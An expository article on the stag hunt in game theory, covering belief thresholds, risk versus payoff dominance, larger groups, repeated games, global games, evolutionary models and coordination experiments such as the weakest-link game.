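# Reaching the better outcome in a stag hunt without binding commitments

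## The stag hunt and what it means to have no binding commitments

The stag hunt is a model of cooperation from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Each player picks either a cooperative action, which gives a good result only if enough of the others also take it, or a safe action, which gives a modest result regardless. Everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) lists situations with this structure. One is team production, where a worker's effort is wasted unless enough colleagues also work hard. Others are certain public goods, economic slumps, and the mutual suspicion between states known in international relations as the security dilemma.

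The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau imagines people before settled society who formed loose groups that obliged nobody to anything and broke up once the need had passed. When a group hunted a deer, each man understood that he had to stay at his post. But if a hare came within reach, he "went after it without scruple" and cared little that his companions lost their prey.

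Rousseau's hunter leaves his post because he does not think past the moment, but modern versions of the story give the hunter a different motive. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose track of each other in the forest. Each must decide whether to keep pursuing the stag, which neither can bring down alone, or settle for a hare, which needs no partner. Both would rather share a stag, but a hunter who leaves does so because she cannot be sure that her partner has stayed. She faces strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other player will do rather than about what the stag is worth.

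The philosopher Brian Skyrms did much to bring the game to other philosophers' attention. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) argued that it deserved at least as much study as the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. He found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a boat, who get nowhere unless both row. Skyrms treats the game as a small model of the social contract. Life without the contract must be stable, or it would be easy to leave, and life under the contract must also be stable, or the contract would not last.

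### Two stable outcomes

The numbers below will serve as the running example. They show what one hunter receives, and the other hunter's position is identical.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

The standard notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, which Szabó and Fáth describe in *Evolutionary games on graphs* as a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player has an incentive to depart alone. If both hunters hunt stag, the outcome is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hare alone would get 3 instead of 5. If both hunt hare, the outcome is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would get 0 instead of 3. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because either hunter would gain by switching alone.

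Both equilibria are strict, meaning that anyone who departs from one alone is worse off. Game theorists have devised many tests to rule out fragile equilibria, but every strict equilibrium passes all the established ones, so a hunter cannot use these tests to work out which of the two to expect.

There are two ways to choose between the equilibria, by payoff and by risk. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium. Here that is all stag, which gives each player 5 rather than 3. The risk depends on how confident a hunter is in her partner.

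### How sure a hunter has to be

A hunter who thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 5*p* from hunting stag, because she gets 5 if he does and nothing otherwise. Hunting hare always gives her 3. Stag is therefore the better choice when 5*p* > 3, or when *p* is above the belief threshold of 0.6. If she thinks he is 55 per cent likely to hunt stag, she should still hunt hare, even though she believes he will probably cooperate. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.6 and neither can gain by changing strategy.

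In a symmetric two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare. At *p* = 0.5, stag has an expected payoff of 2.5 and hare 3. All hare is therefore risk-dominant, even though all stag is payoff-dominant. This conflict arises whenever the threshold is above one half.

*Strategic equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) gives the general formula for the threshold, which uses the loss a player suffers by departing alone from each equilibrium. Here, departing from all stag costs 2 and departing from all hare costs 3. The threshold is the second loss divided by the sum of both, 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6. An organiser can lower it to 0.5 by raising the shared prize from 5 to 6, or by giving the stranded stag hunter 1 instead of 0. Giving each hunter a bonus of 1 whenever the *other* hunts stag, whatever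 she does herself, would make her richer in the good outcome but leave the threshold at 0.6, because it changes neither loss.

Other versions of the game use different payoffs. In Skyrms's version they are 4, 3 and 0, which puts the threshold at 0.75. Van Damme's example pays each player 4 if both hunt stag, while a hare hunter gets 2 if the other also hunts hare and 3 if the other hunts stag, so the threshold is two thirds. A hare hunter in van Damme's game therefore gains when her partner wrongly trusts her to hunt stag, which makes no difference to her payoff in the running example.

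Theorists have disagreed over which criterion should take priority. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both kinds of dominance, ranked payoff dominance first in 1988, assuming that rational players can count on each other's collective rationality. Van Damme did not find their arguments fully convincing, and Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. The assumption is a strong one, as the running example shows. A hunter can agree that all stag is the best outcome, know that her partner agrees, and still put *p* below 0.6 because she does not know how confident he is in her.

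### More than two hunters

Van Damme and Carlsson extend the game to any number of players. The safe action pays a fixed amount *x* between 0 and 1. The cooperative action pays 0 when nobody takes it and 1 when everybody does, and its payoff never falls as the share of the group taking it grows. Dividing the running example's payoffs by five gives the two-player case with *x* = 0.6.

Apart from random mixing, a group of any size is stable only when everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hare. Suppose that some players hunt stag and others hunt hare. If stag currently yields less than hare, the stag hunters want to switch. If it yields more, the hare hunters want to switch, since an extra stag hunter cannot lower the payoff from stag. (Van Damme and Carlsson set aside the case in which the two yield exactly the same.) Even a large majority for stag is therefore unstable if a few players hold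 out.

The rival definitions of the less risky equilibrium all agree for two players, but Van Damme and Carlsson show that they generally give different answers for three or more. "Risk-dominant" therefore has one clear meaning only in two-player games.

In a version closer to Rousseau's own story, each hunter has an independent chance, ε, of coming across a hare so tempting that he would take it even if he were certain of the stag, and one absence ruins the hunt. A hunter who meets no such hare can still rationally stay at his post if the probability that all the others stay, (1 − ε)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, is at least *x*, where *n* is the number of hunters. With *x* = 0.6, two hunters can tolerate a 40 per cent chance of distraction each, but ten can tolerate only about 5.5 per cent each. Hume had already seen that cooperation is harder in larger groups. He wrote that two neighbours can easily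 agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot.

The many-player version that economists have tested most is the weakest-link game, or minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort level, say a whole number from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice in the group sets the result for everyone, as the slowest worker sets the pace of a production line. A player's payoff is

*a* × (lowest effort in the group) − *b* × (own effort), with *a* greater than *b* and *b* greater than zero.

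With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, each player gets 7 if everyone chooses 7, and 1 if everyone chooses 1. If one player chooses 1 and the rest choose 7, the low player gets 1 and each of the others gets −5. The game has seven equilibria, one for each level of effort that everyone could choose together. A player who goes one step above the group loses *b* and gains nothing, while a player who goes one step below saves *b* but loses the larger amount *a*. With only two levels of effort, the game is an ordinary stag hunt, since low effort gives the same payoff whatever the others do and high effort gives a higher payoff only if everyone chooses it. Economists call it a coordination failure when players settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

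### Contracts, irreversible acts and statements

People call almost anything a commitment, from a signed contract to a remark over dinner. The running example shows how these work differently in a stag hunt.

An enforceable contract changes the payoffs because someone outside the game will punish a breach. Suppose the hunters have agreed to hunt stag, and a court will take 1 from anyone who hunts hare instead. Hunting hare now yields 2, and the belief threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4. With any fine above 3, stag becomes the better choice whatever the other hunter does.

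An irreversible act removes an option. Suppose one hunter can catch hares only with snares, and burns them in front of his partner. He can no longer hunt hare, so she can set *p* to 1 and choose between 5 for stag and 3 for hare. This is enough for two hunters if she sees the fire before she chooses and knows he has no spare snares. It may not be enough in a larger group, because the others still have reason to doubt one another.

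A statement that a hunter can withdraw neither changes his payoffs nor removes an option. If he says "I will be at my post tomorrow", he can still hunt hare and get 3. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk when sending them does not itself lower the sender's payoff. Visible preparation that he can still abandon, such as digging half a pit for the stag, is similar, though it may take effort and be better evidence than words. Such statements and preparations can have influence only through *p*, the partner's belief about what he will do.

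The contract and the burnt snares are binding commitments, but the statement and the half-dug pit are not. Van Damme defines noncooperative games as those with no external mechanism for enforcing agreements or commitments, and concludes that a recommendation to the players has to be self-enforcing, meaning each must want to follow it when the others do. This definition rules out contracts but not burnt snares, so a stag hunt without binding commitments is a narrower case, in which the players can offer each other only words and acts they can take back.

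### Why expectation is enough, and why it is hard to reach

All stag meets the self-enforcing requirement. A hunter who expects her partner to hunt stag would lower her own payoff by 2 if she switched to hare, so she hunts stag without anyone having to watch or threaten her. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that players therefore do not need binding agreements to reach the efficient outcome. They add that it is far from clear that players will reach it, since all hare is also self-enforcing. A hunter who expects her partner to hunt hare does better hunting hare herself, and if he reasons the same way, both expectations prove correct.

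People can agree on the best outcome and still doubt that the other person will act on it. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a player who takes a bet wins $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is plainly the best outcome, but the belief threshold is 0.9, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over. The bet is a counterexample to an argument that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, which holds that the hunters know they would talk each other into stag if they could speak, and so can reach that conclusion in silence. Van Damme and Carlsson think this argument comes close to assuming the cooperation that it sets out to explain.

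Skyrms also complains that the theory of rational choice doesn't explain how or why hare hunters would change their minds about what the others will do, which each must do to become a stag hunter. He therefore turned to models in which behaviour spreads through a population as people copy what works. The results are discouraging at first. With the payoffs of the running example and hunters who meet at random, stag does better than hare only while more than 60 per cent of the population hunt stag. Below that share, stag hunting declines until everyone hunts hare. Occasional random changes of behaviour can move a population from hare to stag, but they can also move it back, and when such changes are rare the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

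The results improved when Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle let the hunters learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters learned to seek out other stag hunters, because this gave them higher payoffs. If the hunters changed partners quickly and strategies slowly, the rest of the group then came to hunt stag too, by imitation. But when each hunter instead chose the best reply to her last partner, the population split permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters, and the two groups never interacted.

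## Checking that the situation is a stag hunt

People often mistake a stag hunt for the prisoner's dilemma or chicken, where cooperation would also leave everyone better off. You can distinguish the three games by comparing four payoffs. R (reward) is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker's payoff). In the running example, R is 5, T and P are both 3, and S is 0.

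All three games have R above P, so both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. They differ in where T and S fall.

| Game | Ranking | Best choice if the other will cooperate | Best choice if the other will defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Cooperate | Defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate |

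Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but if she is sure the other will not, she is better off swerving herself.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (2016) names two payoff differences that distinguish a stag hunt from similar games. Greed is T − R, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the extra loss from cooperating alone. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, only fear is positive in a stag hunt, and only greed is positive in chicken.

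An organiser can therefore ask each player two questions. If you were certain that the others would do their part, would you do yours? If you were certain that they would not, would you still do yours? A player in a stag hunt answers yes to the first and no to the second. Answering no to both indicates a prisoner's dilemma, and answering no and then yes indicates chicken. Someone who answers yes to both would cooperate whatever the others did. The organiser has to ask everyone, because payoffs can differ between players, and joint cooperation is unstable if even one person would defect on willing partners. A player who means to exploit the others has a reason to lie and answer yes to the first question, so the organiser should also work out separately what each player would gain by quietly defecting.

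The answers depend on which action the questions are about. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, uses nuclear weapons as an example. A country loses 1 by building them but can then take 2 from an unarmed rival. If both build, neither can take anything. A country that builds alone therefore gets 1 and its rival gets −2, while both get 0 if neither builds and −1 if both do. These payoffs make building a prisoner's dilemma. Under a few assumptions, the post classes the separate decision to use the weapons as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will.

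### Trust in the wrong game, enforcement in the wrong game

An organiser who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will rely on trust even though each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If friendly meetings convince both players that the other will cooperate, each expects 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so both defect and get 1. In chicken, reassurance can do harm, because a driver who was about to swerve has no reason to once she is sure that the other will.

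The opposite mistake is to demand enforcement where assurance would be enough. Hunters who already want to hunt stag together may hold out for a treaty or an inspector and keep hunting hare in the meantime. With enforcement, they would need less confidence in each other to hunt stag, but enforcement takes time and money. A group that wrongly thinks it needs enforcement will not try to hunt stag when none is available. Stag hunts are also called assurance games, as *Why cultural distance can promote* (2024) notes, because cautious players need assurance.

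Bruns (2018) argues in *From Tragedy to Win-win* that changing the payoffs can turn one game into another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator cuts T from 3 to 1.5, which is below R, so the game becomes a stag hunt with a belief threshold of two thirds. If a cooperator whose partner defects also receives 1.5 in compensation, S rises above P, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Someone outside the game has to collect the penalty and pay the compensation, but repeating the game can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without an outsider.

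### How repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

Skyrms supposed that two players in a prisoner's dilemma have a 0.6 probability of playing another round after each one. (This is unrelated to the belief threshold of 0.6 in the running example.) He allowed them only two strategies. A player can cooperate until the other defects and defect from then on, or always defect. Subtracting 1 from Skyrms's payoffs in each round gives T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, the expected totals are as follows.

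| | The other cooperates until betrayed | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 5 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Two conditional cooperators each get 2 per round, for an average total of 5, and two constant defectors each get 1 per round, for an average total of 2.5. When the two types meet, the defector gets 3 in the first round and the cooperator gets 0. Both then get 1 in each later round. There are 1.5 later rounds on average, so the defector's average total is 4.5 and the cooperator's is 1.5.

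The payoffs in the new table are ranked as in a stag hunt. A player who expects the other to cooperate conditionally now loses 0.5 by always defecting, and one who expects the other to always defect loses 1 by cooperating first. Conditional cooperation is therefore the better choice when the player believes the other will cooperate conditionally with probability above 1/(0.5 + 1), or two thirds.

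A longer future lowers the threshold. If the probability of another round is 0.75, the totals become 8, 6, 4 and 3, and the threshold falls to one third. For these payoffs, the threshold is (1 − *w*)/*w*, where *w* is the probability of another round. When *w* is 0.5 or less, the repeated game is not a stag hunt, because cooperating never beats defecting from the start. When *w* is above two thirds, cooperation is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The threshold falls because misplaced trust hurts a player in only one round, however long the relationship lasts, while the value of continued cooperation grows with the expected number of rounds.

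Skyrms reads this as an exact version of Thomas Hobbes's reply to the Fool, a character in *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement when doing so benefits him. Hobbes answers that nobody will knowingly take such a person into a society again. But Skyrms notes that this persuades the Fool only if he believes that the people around him are not fools too. If he expects them to defect regardless, he should also defect. Repetition has turned a game in which cooperation was hopeless into one in which it depends on the players' confidence that others will cooperate.

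The argument also requires each player to see what the other did, so secret breaches, such as doping in sport, weaken it. A known last round weakens it too. Both players will defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A reader of a post by Abram Demski, discussed below, raised this objection, arguing that all human games must end because human lives are finite. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can still be an equilibrium when the players don't know how many rounds remain, and that it is very nearly an equilibrium in a very long game with a known end. For example, over 100 rounds with the payoffs above, a player who defects only in the last round gets 201 instead of 200. People who don't pursue gains that small can keep cooperating.

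In biology's haystack model, the descendants of a group's founders interact only with one another for several generations before the groups mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haystack PDs Become Stag Hunts* shows that any prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt in this model if the groups stay separate for enough generations.

### Agreeing on which stag to hunt

*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (Demski, 2020) argues that situations like Skyrms's repeated game are the normal case. People usually meet again, have reputations to protect, can sign contracts, or know a good deal about how the others think. Each of these can make joint cooperation stable. Contracts don't help a group that has nobody to enforce them, but the other three may.

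The second half of Demski's title refers to Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Demski's example is two friends who want to meet at a pub, where Alice prefers the Xavier and Bob the Yggdrasil. If they meet at the Xavier, Alice gets 20 and Bob gets 10, and at the Yggdrasil the payoffs are reversed. If each goes alone to their favourite, both get 2. Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, but neither equilibrium is better for both friends, so they cannot use payoff dominance to choose between them as they could in a stag hunt. Game theorists traditionally call this game the battle of the sexes.

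A repeated prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty once players can use more than two strategies. With the payoffs used above, Alice could announce that she will cooperate in only two thirds of the rounds and will defect forever unless Bob cooperates in all of them. If Bob accepted, she would average 2⅓ a round and he would average 1⅓, which is unfair to him but still better than the 1 he would get from permanent defection. According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any division that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. If Alice and Bob each insist on terms that the other rejects, they may end up defecting forever although both wanted to cooperate.

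Demski concludes that most problems of collective action are really bargaining problems. Many resemble a stag hunt with several stags, where the hunters must all pursue the same stag but each can still catch a hare alone. Assurance is not enough in these cases, because players can be sure that the others will cooperate on something but not know on what. An organiser should therefore ask the players to describe the good outcome they have in mind and compare the answers.

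The evidence for "most" is thin. One reader tested the claim on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma. The reader classed climate negotiations, personal relationships, the nuclear arms race and doping as problems of choosing between cooperative outcomes, although in doping only the negotiations over the testing rules fit, not the athlete's own choice. The reader excluded advertising because the law generally forbids rival companies to agree to advertise less. Five cases are too few to establish how common each game is. Demski later wrote that the post needed a major rewrite and that he might have chosen the wrong central narrative. His argument gives better support for the claim that repeated games can take this form than for the claim that they usually do.

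### Projects that pay more with each person who joins

In LessWrong's short glossary entry *Stag Hunt*, a player gains from hunting stag only if everyone else hunts it too. Many real projects have some value even when some people don't take part. A neighbourhood watch with seven members is less useful than one with ten, but it still does some good. Treating such a project as all-or-nothing overstates how confident people need to be that others will join.

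The table compares three projects for a group of ten. Anyone who stays out gets 3. The last column shows how likely each of the other nine must be to join for joining to be worthwhile, assuming they decide independently.

| What each person who joins gets | If all ten join | If one joins alone | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 if all ten join, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 | 94.5 per cent |
| Half the number who join | 5 | 0.5 | 56 per cent |
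| 3 plus a fifth of the number who join | 5 | 3.2 | None |

All three projects give the same benefit when everyone takes part. The second is still a stag hunt, because someone who joins alone does worse than someone who stays out, but it can succeed with a few people absent, so joining requires much less confidence in the others. The third is not a stag hunt, because even the first person to join gains, and each newcomer makes the project more attractive to the next. People who describe it as a coordination problem are waiting for one another unnecessarily. The test is whether the first few people to join would lose by it, and an organiser can sometimes redesign a project so that they don't.

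### When caution looks like betrayal

In *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"*, Raemon (2019) describes a common frustration in which someone sees a solution that would work if everybody took part, starts doing their share, and resents the others when they don't follow. Raemon argues that hare is usually the focal point in modern Western society, and that anyone who wants people to hunt stag has to work to make the plan common knowledge, so that everyone knows about it and knows that the others know. Raemon acknowledges that some communities have norms that favour stag. The claim that hare is the usual focal point rests on personal experience rather than data, and it is most plausible where the belief threshold is high. In the repeated game with a threshold of one third, hare is a much less obvious default.

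An example that Raemon borrows from the writer Duncan Sabien shows why people with the same payoffs can differ in how much risk they will accept. Five hunters share whatever they catch. Hunting stag costs each of them 5 and brings in 50 if all five take part, for a net gain of 5 each. Hunting hare costs 1 and brings in 3. If one hunter goes after a hare while the other four hunt stag, each of the four ends up 4.4 worse off. Alexis, who starts with 15, can absorb that loss. Elliott, who starts with 5, is left with 0.6, too little even for a hare hunt. Elliott may therefore want the stag as much as Alexis does but need far more certainty before joining in.

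Sabien describes how conflict starts in such a group. One member thinks it is obviously time to hunt stag, acts on that belief, and feels betrayed whenever somebody plays safe. The others feel judged by a standard they never accepted. Sabien sides only partly with the cautious members, because some gains require people to commit everything they have.

TurnTrout's *What counts as defection?* (2020) gives a definition that helps to sort out such complaints. A player defects by raising their own payoff at the expense of the group. In the running example, hunting hare gives a hunter a higher expected payoff than hunting stag if the probability *p* that her partner hunts stag is below 0.6, and it reduces the pair's combined expected payoff if *p* is above 0.3. So hunting hare is a defection only when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6. If *p* is below 0.3, hunting hare is better for the pair as well as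 for her. If *p* is above 0.6, hunting hare lowers her own expected payoff, so she has made a mistake rather than taken advantage of anyone.

The two hunters may disagree about which of these happened. Suppose Ann takes Ben's nod as a promise and is certain that she will be at her post. When Ben hunts hare, she thinks he has lowered his own payoff by 2 and hers by 5 for nothing. Ben thought they had only been chatting about a hunt and put the chance of Ann turning up at 0.2, so he thinks he saved what he could from a plan that was unlikely to happen. In a comment on Raemon's post, TurnTrout says such differences in belief are one source of disputes about who has defected. Another is disagreement about whose payoffs count, and how much.

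Raemon describes an office where colleagues met on Fridays to discuss strategy. Raemon thought one discussion was wandering, said so, and then opened a laptop and stopped paying attention, partly as a punishment. A colleague later explained that he needed wandering conversations to think, and that he had never been able to reach a real decision in the brisk meetings Raemon admired. The two had never agreed on what a good meeting was, so the colleague had not been shirking a shared plan.

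## Working out how much confidence the players need

Once the players agree on which stag to hunt, they still have to trust one another to turn up. With the payoffs in the running example, two hunters each need to be at least 60 per cent sure that the other will come. If the hunt needs everyone in a larger group, each hunter has to be at least 60 per cent sure that *all* the others will come, which takes far more confidence in each of them.

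### From two hunters to ten

If ten hunters decide independently, a hunter needs each of the other nine to be about 94.5 per cent reliable, as in the earlier examples, because 0.945<sup>9</sup> is about 0.6. For a group of *n* hunters, the required reliability is 0.6<sup>1/(*n* − 1)</sup>.

| Hunters, all of them necessary | How reliable each of the others must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60 per cent |
| 3 | 77.5 per cent |
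| 5 | 88 per cent |
| 10 | 94.5 per cent |
| 50 | 99 per cent |

Even if nine people each keep nine appointments out of ten, all nine will turn up only 39 per cent of the time.

Hunters need less confidence in each other if the organiser plans a hunt that can succeed with a few of them missing. If any nine of the ten can bring down the stag, and everyone who comes still gets 5, joining is worthwhile when each of the others is about 85 per cent likely to come. If any eight can do it, 75 per cent is enough. Nobody gains by staying away, since a hare is still worth only 3.

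These figures assume that the hunters decide independently. If all nine others base their decisions on the same thing, such as the weather, either all of them will come or none will, and 60 per cent confidence is enough however large the group is.

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), Vespa, Weidman and Wilson tested which assumption better predicts behaviour. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a three-in-four chance of another round. As in Skyrms's version, a player in effect chooses between cooperating until someone defects and always defecting. A player earned $20 in a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Whatever the others did, defecting paid a fixed amount more than cooperating in that round, either $9 or $1. The 252 students played 20 such games with changing partners, and the last two columns show how often they cooperated in the final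 five.

| Group size | Gain from defecting | Threshold if others act independently | Threshold if others act as one | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 4% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 4% | 36% | 18% |

Cooperation nearly vanished when the group grew from two to four with the same payoffs, so the students did not treat the others as a single block. The independent threshold predicted the later rounds fairly well, since pairs with the $9 temptation and groups of four with the $1 temptation cooperated about equally often. It predicted the first round less well. In the groups of ten, more than a third of players began by cooperating, although at that rate the chance that all nine others would cooperate was below one in 10,000, and no player saw it happen in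 those final games. An organiser who counts only how many people say they are willing to start would badly overestimate the chance that everyone in such a group will cooperate.

### How a little doubt about the hare rules out the stag

A hunter who knows her threshold still needs a way to form a belief about her partner. Carlsson and van Damme found one by making the players slightly unsure of the payoffs. In what they called a global game, each player has a separate, slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

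Suppose the value of a hare in the running example can vary. Each hunter still gets 5 if both hunt stag, and a hunter who hunts stag alone still gets 0. Before going out, each hunter glimpses the hares and estimates what one is worth. The errors are small and independent, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Before seeing the hares, the hunters think all values across a wide range are equally likely.

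A hunter whose estimate is above 5 will hunt hare, because hunting stag is worth only 5 even if her partner is certain to join her. If her estimate is 5, her partner's is as likely to be above hers as below it, so there is at least an even chance that he will hunt hare. Stag is therefore worth at most 2.5 to her, and she hunts hare too. She would do the same if her estimate were slightly lower, say 4.9.

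Her partner can work this out, and she can work out that he has. Each now expects the other to hunt hare at any estimate above 4.9, so the same reasoning applies to a hunter whose estimate is exactly 4.9. The point at which they switch to hare keeps falling as long as a hare at that point is worth more than 2.5.

The argument also works upwards from low hare values. If a hare isn't worth the effort of catching, so that its value is below 0, everyone hunts stag. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 0 therefore has at least an even chance that her partner will hunt stag, which makes stag worth at least 2.5 to her. Repeating this reasoning raises the estimate below which hunters choose stag until it also reaches 2.5.

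So the hunters choose stag when a hare seems worth less than 2.5 and hare when it seems worth more. In the running example a hare is worth 3, so both hunt hare, even though each is certain that a hare is worth much less than a shared stag. If both had known the exact value, hunting stag together would still have been an equilibrium.

Risk dominance selects the same outcome, since a hare worth 2.5 puts the belief threshold at exactly one half. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the rule that cooperation is risk-dominant as long as a hare is worth less than half a stag.

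Larger groups do worse. When all ten hunters are needed, a hunter at the switching point is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten estimates. The other nine will all hunt stag only if her estimate is the highest, which has a probability of one in ten. Her expected payoff from stag is therefore 0.5, so the group hunts stag only if a hare is worth less than that. If any eight hunters are enough, the switching point rises to 1.5. Even in the project from the previous section, which paid everyone half the number who joined, the switching point is only 2.75, so players still choose the safe payoff of 3.

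The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The hunters must think it possible that a hare is worth more than 5 or less than 0, or the reasoning has nowhere to start.
- They must form their estimates separately. If both read the same accurate report on the hares, each knows what the other has read, and both equilibria can return.
- They must maximise their expected payoffs and trust each other to reason through many steps. If the errors can be anything up to 0.1 in either direction, it takes about 35 rounds of reasoning to bring the switching point from 5 down to 3.

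Few people reason 35 steps ahead, although they might learn a similar rule from experience. Private errors about payoffs also seem to matter less in the laboratory than uncertainty about how many people are playing. In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, uncertainty about the number of players changed behaviour more, and behaviour under it came closer to the theoretical prediction.

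### Rare mistakes and uneven information

Another argument for hare, which does not require any such reasoning, comes from models published in 1993 by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately by Peyton Young. In these models, members of a population usually choose the best response to recent play but occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, the population spends most of its time in whichever equilibrium is harder to leave through such mistakes.

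Suppose five hunters meet in pairs, with the payoffs of the running example, and each chooses the best reply to what the other four did last time. If all five have been hunting stag and two of them hunt hare by mistake in the same round, the other three see only half of their possible partners hunting stag. That is below the threshold of 60 per cent, so they switch to hare, and soon all five hunt hare. To return to stag, four of the five have to hunt stag by mistake in the same round. If each hunter errs once in a hundred rounds, two or more will err together about once in a thousand rounds, but four or more will do so only about once in 20 million.

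A large population may never reach the predicted long-run outcome. Among 100 hunters, it takes about 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave all stag and about 60 to leave all hare. With the same error rate, the chance of even 40 mistakes in one round is less than one in 10<sup>50</sup>. A population that already hunts stag can therefore safely ignore the long-run prediction, and one that hunts hare should not count on chance mistakes to move it to stag. The result is more useful as a warning to small groups, where a couple of mistakes can end years of cooperation.

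These models also assume that a population left alone will settle on a single action. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, show that it can instead settle into a permanent mixture of the two actions when some people are much better informed than others. In their model, people occasionally leave and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer looks at what a random sample of people are doing and chooses the best reply to that sample. If all newcomers look at the same number of people, and that number is more than one, no mixture is stable. A mixture can be stable if some newcomers look at a few people and others at a great many.

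In the running example, a newcomer who knows the true share of stag hunters will hunt stag whenever it is above 60 per cent. A newcomer who looks at only two people will hunt stag only if both of them do, because one out of two is below that threshold. Suppose that 40 per cent of newcomers know the true share and 60 per cent look at two people. If almost everyone hunts stag at first, the share will gradually fall to two thirds and stay there. At that point, all the newcomers who know the true share hunt stag, and so do the 44 per cent of the others who happen to see two stag hunters. In 44 per cent of randomly formed pairs, one hunter goes after the stag and the other after a hare.

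Arigapudi and colleagues did not add rare mistakes to their model, so they have not shown that the 1993 prediction fails. But they show that a group can get stuck part of the way to cooperation, with a minority who hunt hare because they judge everyone by the one or two people they know. Better information about the group would help that minority more than persuasion would.

### Groups that choose without talking

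In the best-known experiment on large groups, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people play the weakest-link game, in which each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every level of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every level of their own. Everyone would earn $1.30 a round if all chose 7, but only 70 cents if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

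Hardly anyone chose the lowest level in the first round. But one low choice was enough to reduce everyone else's payoff, and players who had chosen high lowered their effort in later rounds. The lowest effort fell to 1 in all seven groups within a few rounds and stayed there. When Van Huyck and colleagues had fixed pairs play the same game, most pairs reached 7.

The group calculation above helps explain the gap. If the only choices were 1 and 7, a player would need to be 50 per cent sure that nobody else would choose 1. That means being 50 per cent sure of the other player in a pair, but 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14 players in a group of 15.

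Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argued that strategic uncertainty drove these patterns and that the usual ways of ruling out equilibria could not explain them. The players' early experience also mattered. In later experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil, the median choice, rather than the lowest, determined the result, and groups quickly settled at the first round's median.

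Effort costs also affect how much effort players choose, although changing these costs leaves the equilibria the same as long as raising everyone's effort is worth the cost. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had pairs choose efforts between $1.10 and $1.70, and paid each player the lower of the two efforts minus a share of their own effort. Efforts moved towards the top of the range when the share was a quarter and towards the bottom when it was three quarters.

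Li, Cong and Wang (2018), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*, found the same pattern in a model where people imitate successful behaviour and occasionally switch at random. When random switching is rare, full effort is most common if its cost is below half the benefit, and no effort is most common if its cost is above half. For a pair, these conditions correspond to a belief threshold below or above one half. They also found that high effort can survive at greater cost if people interact only within small groups, move between them at a moderate rate, and prefer the successful ones.

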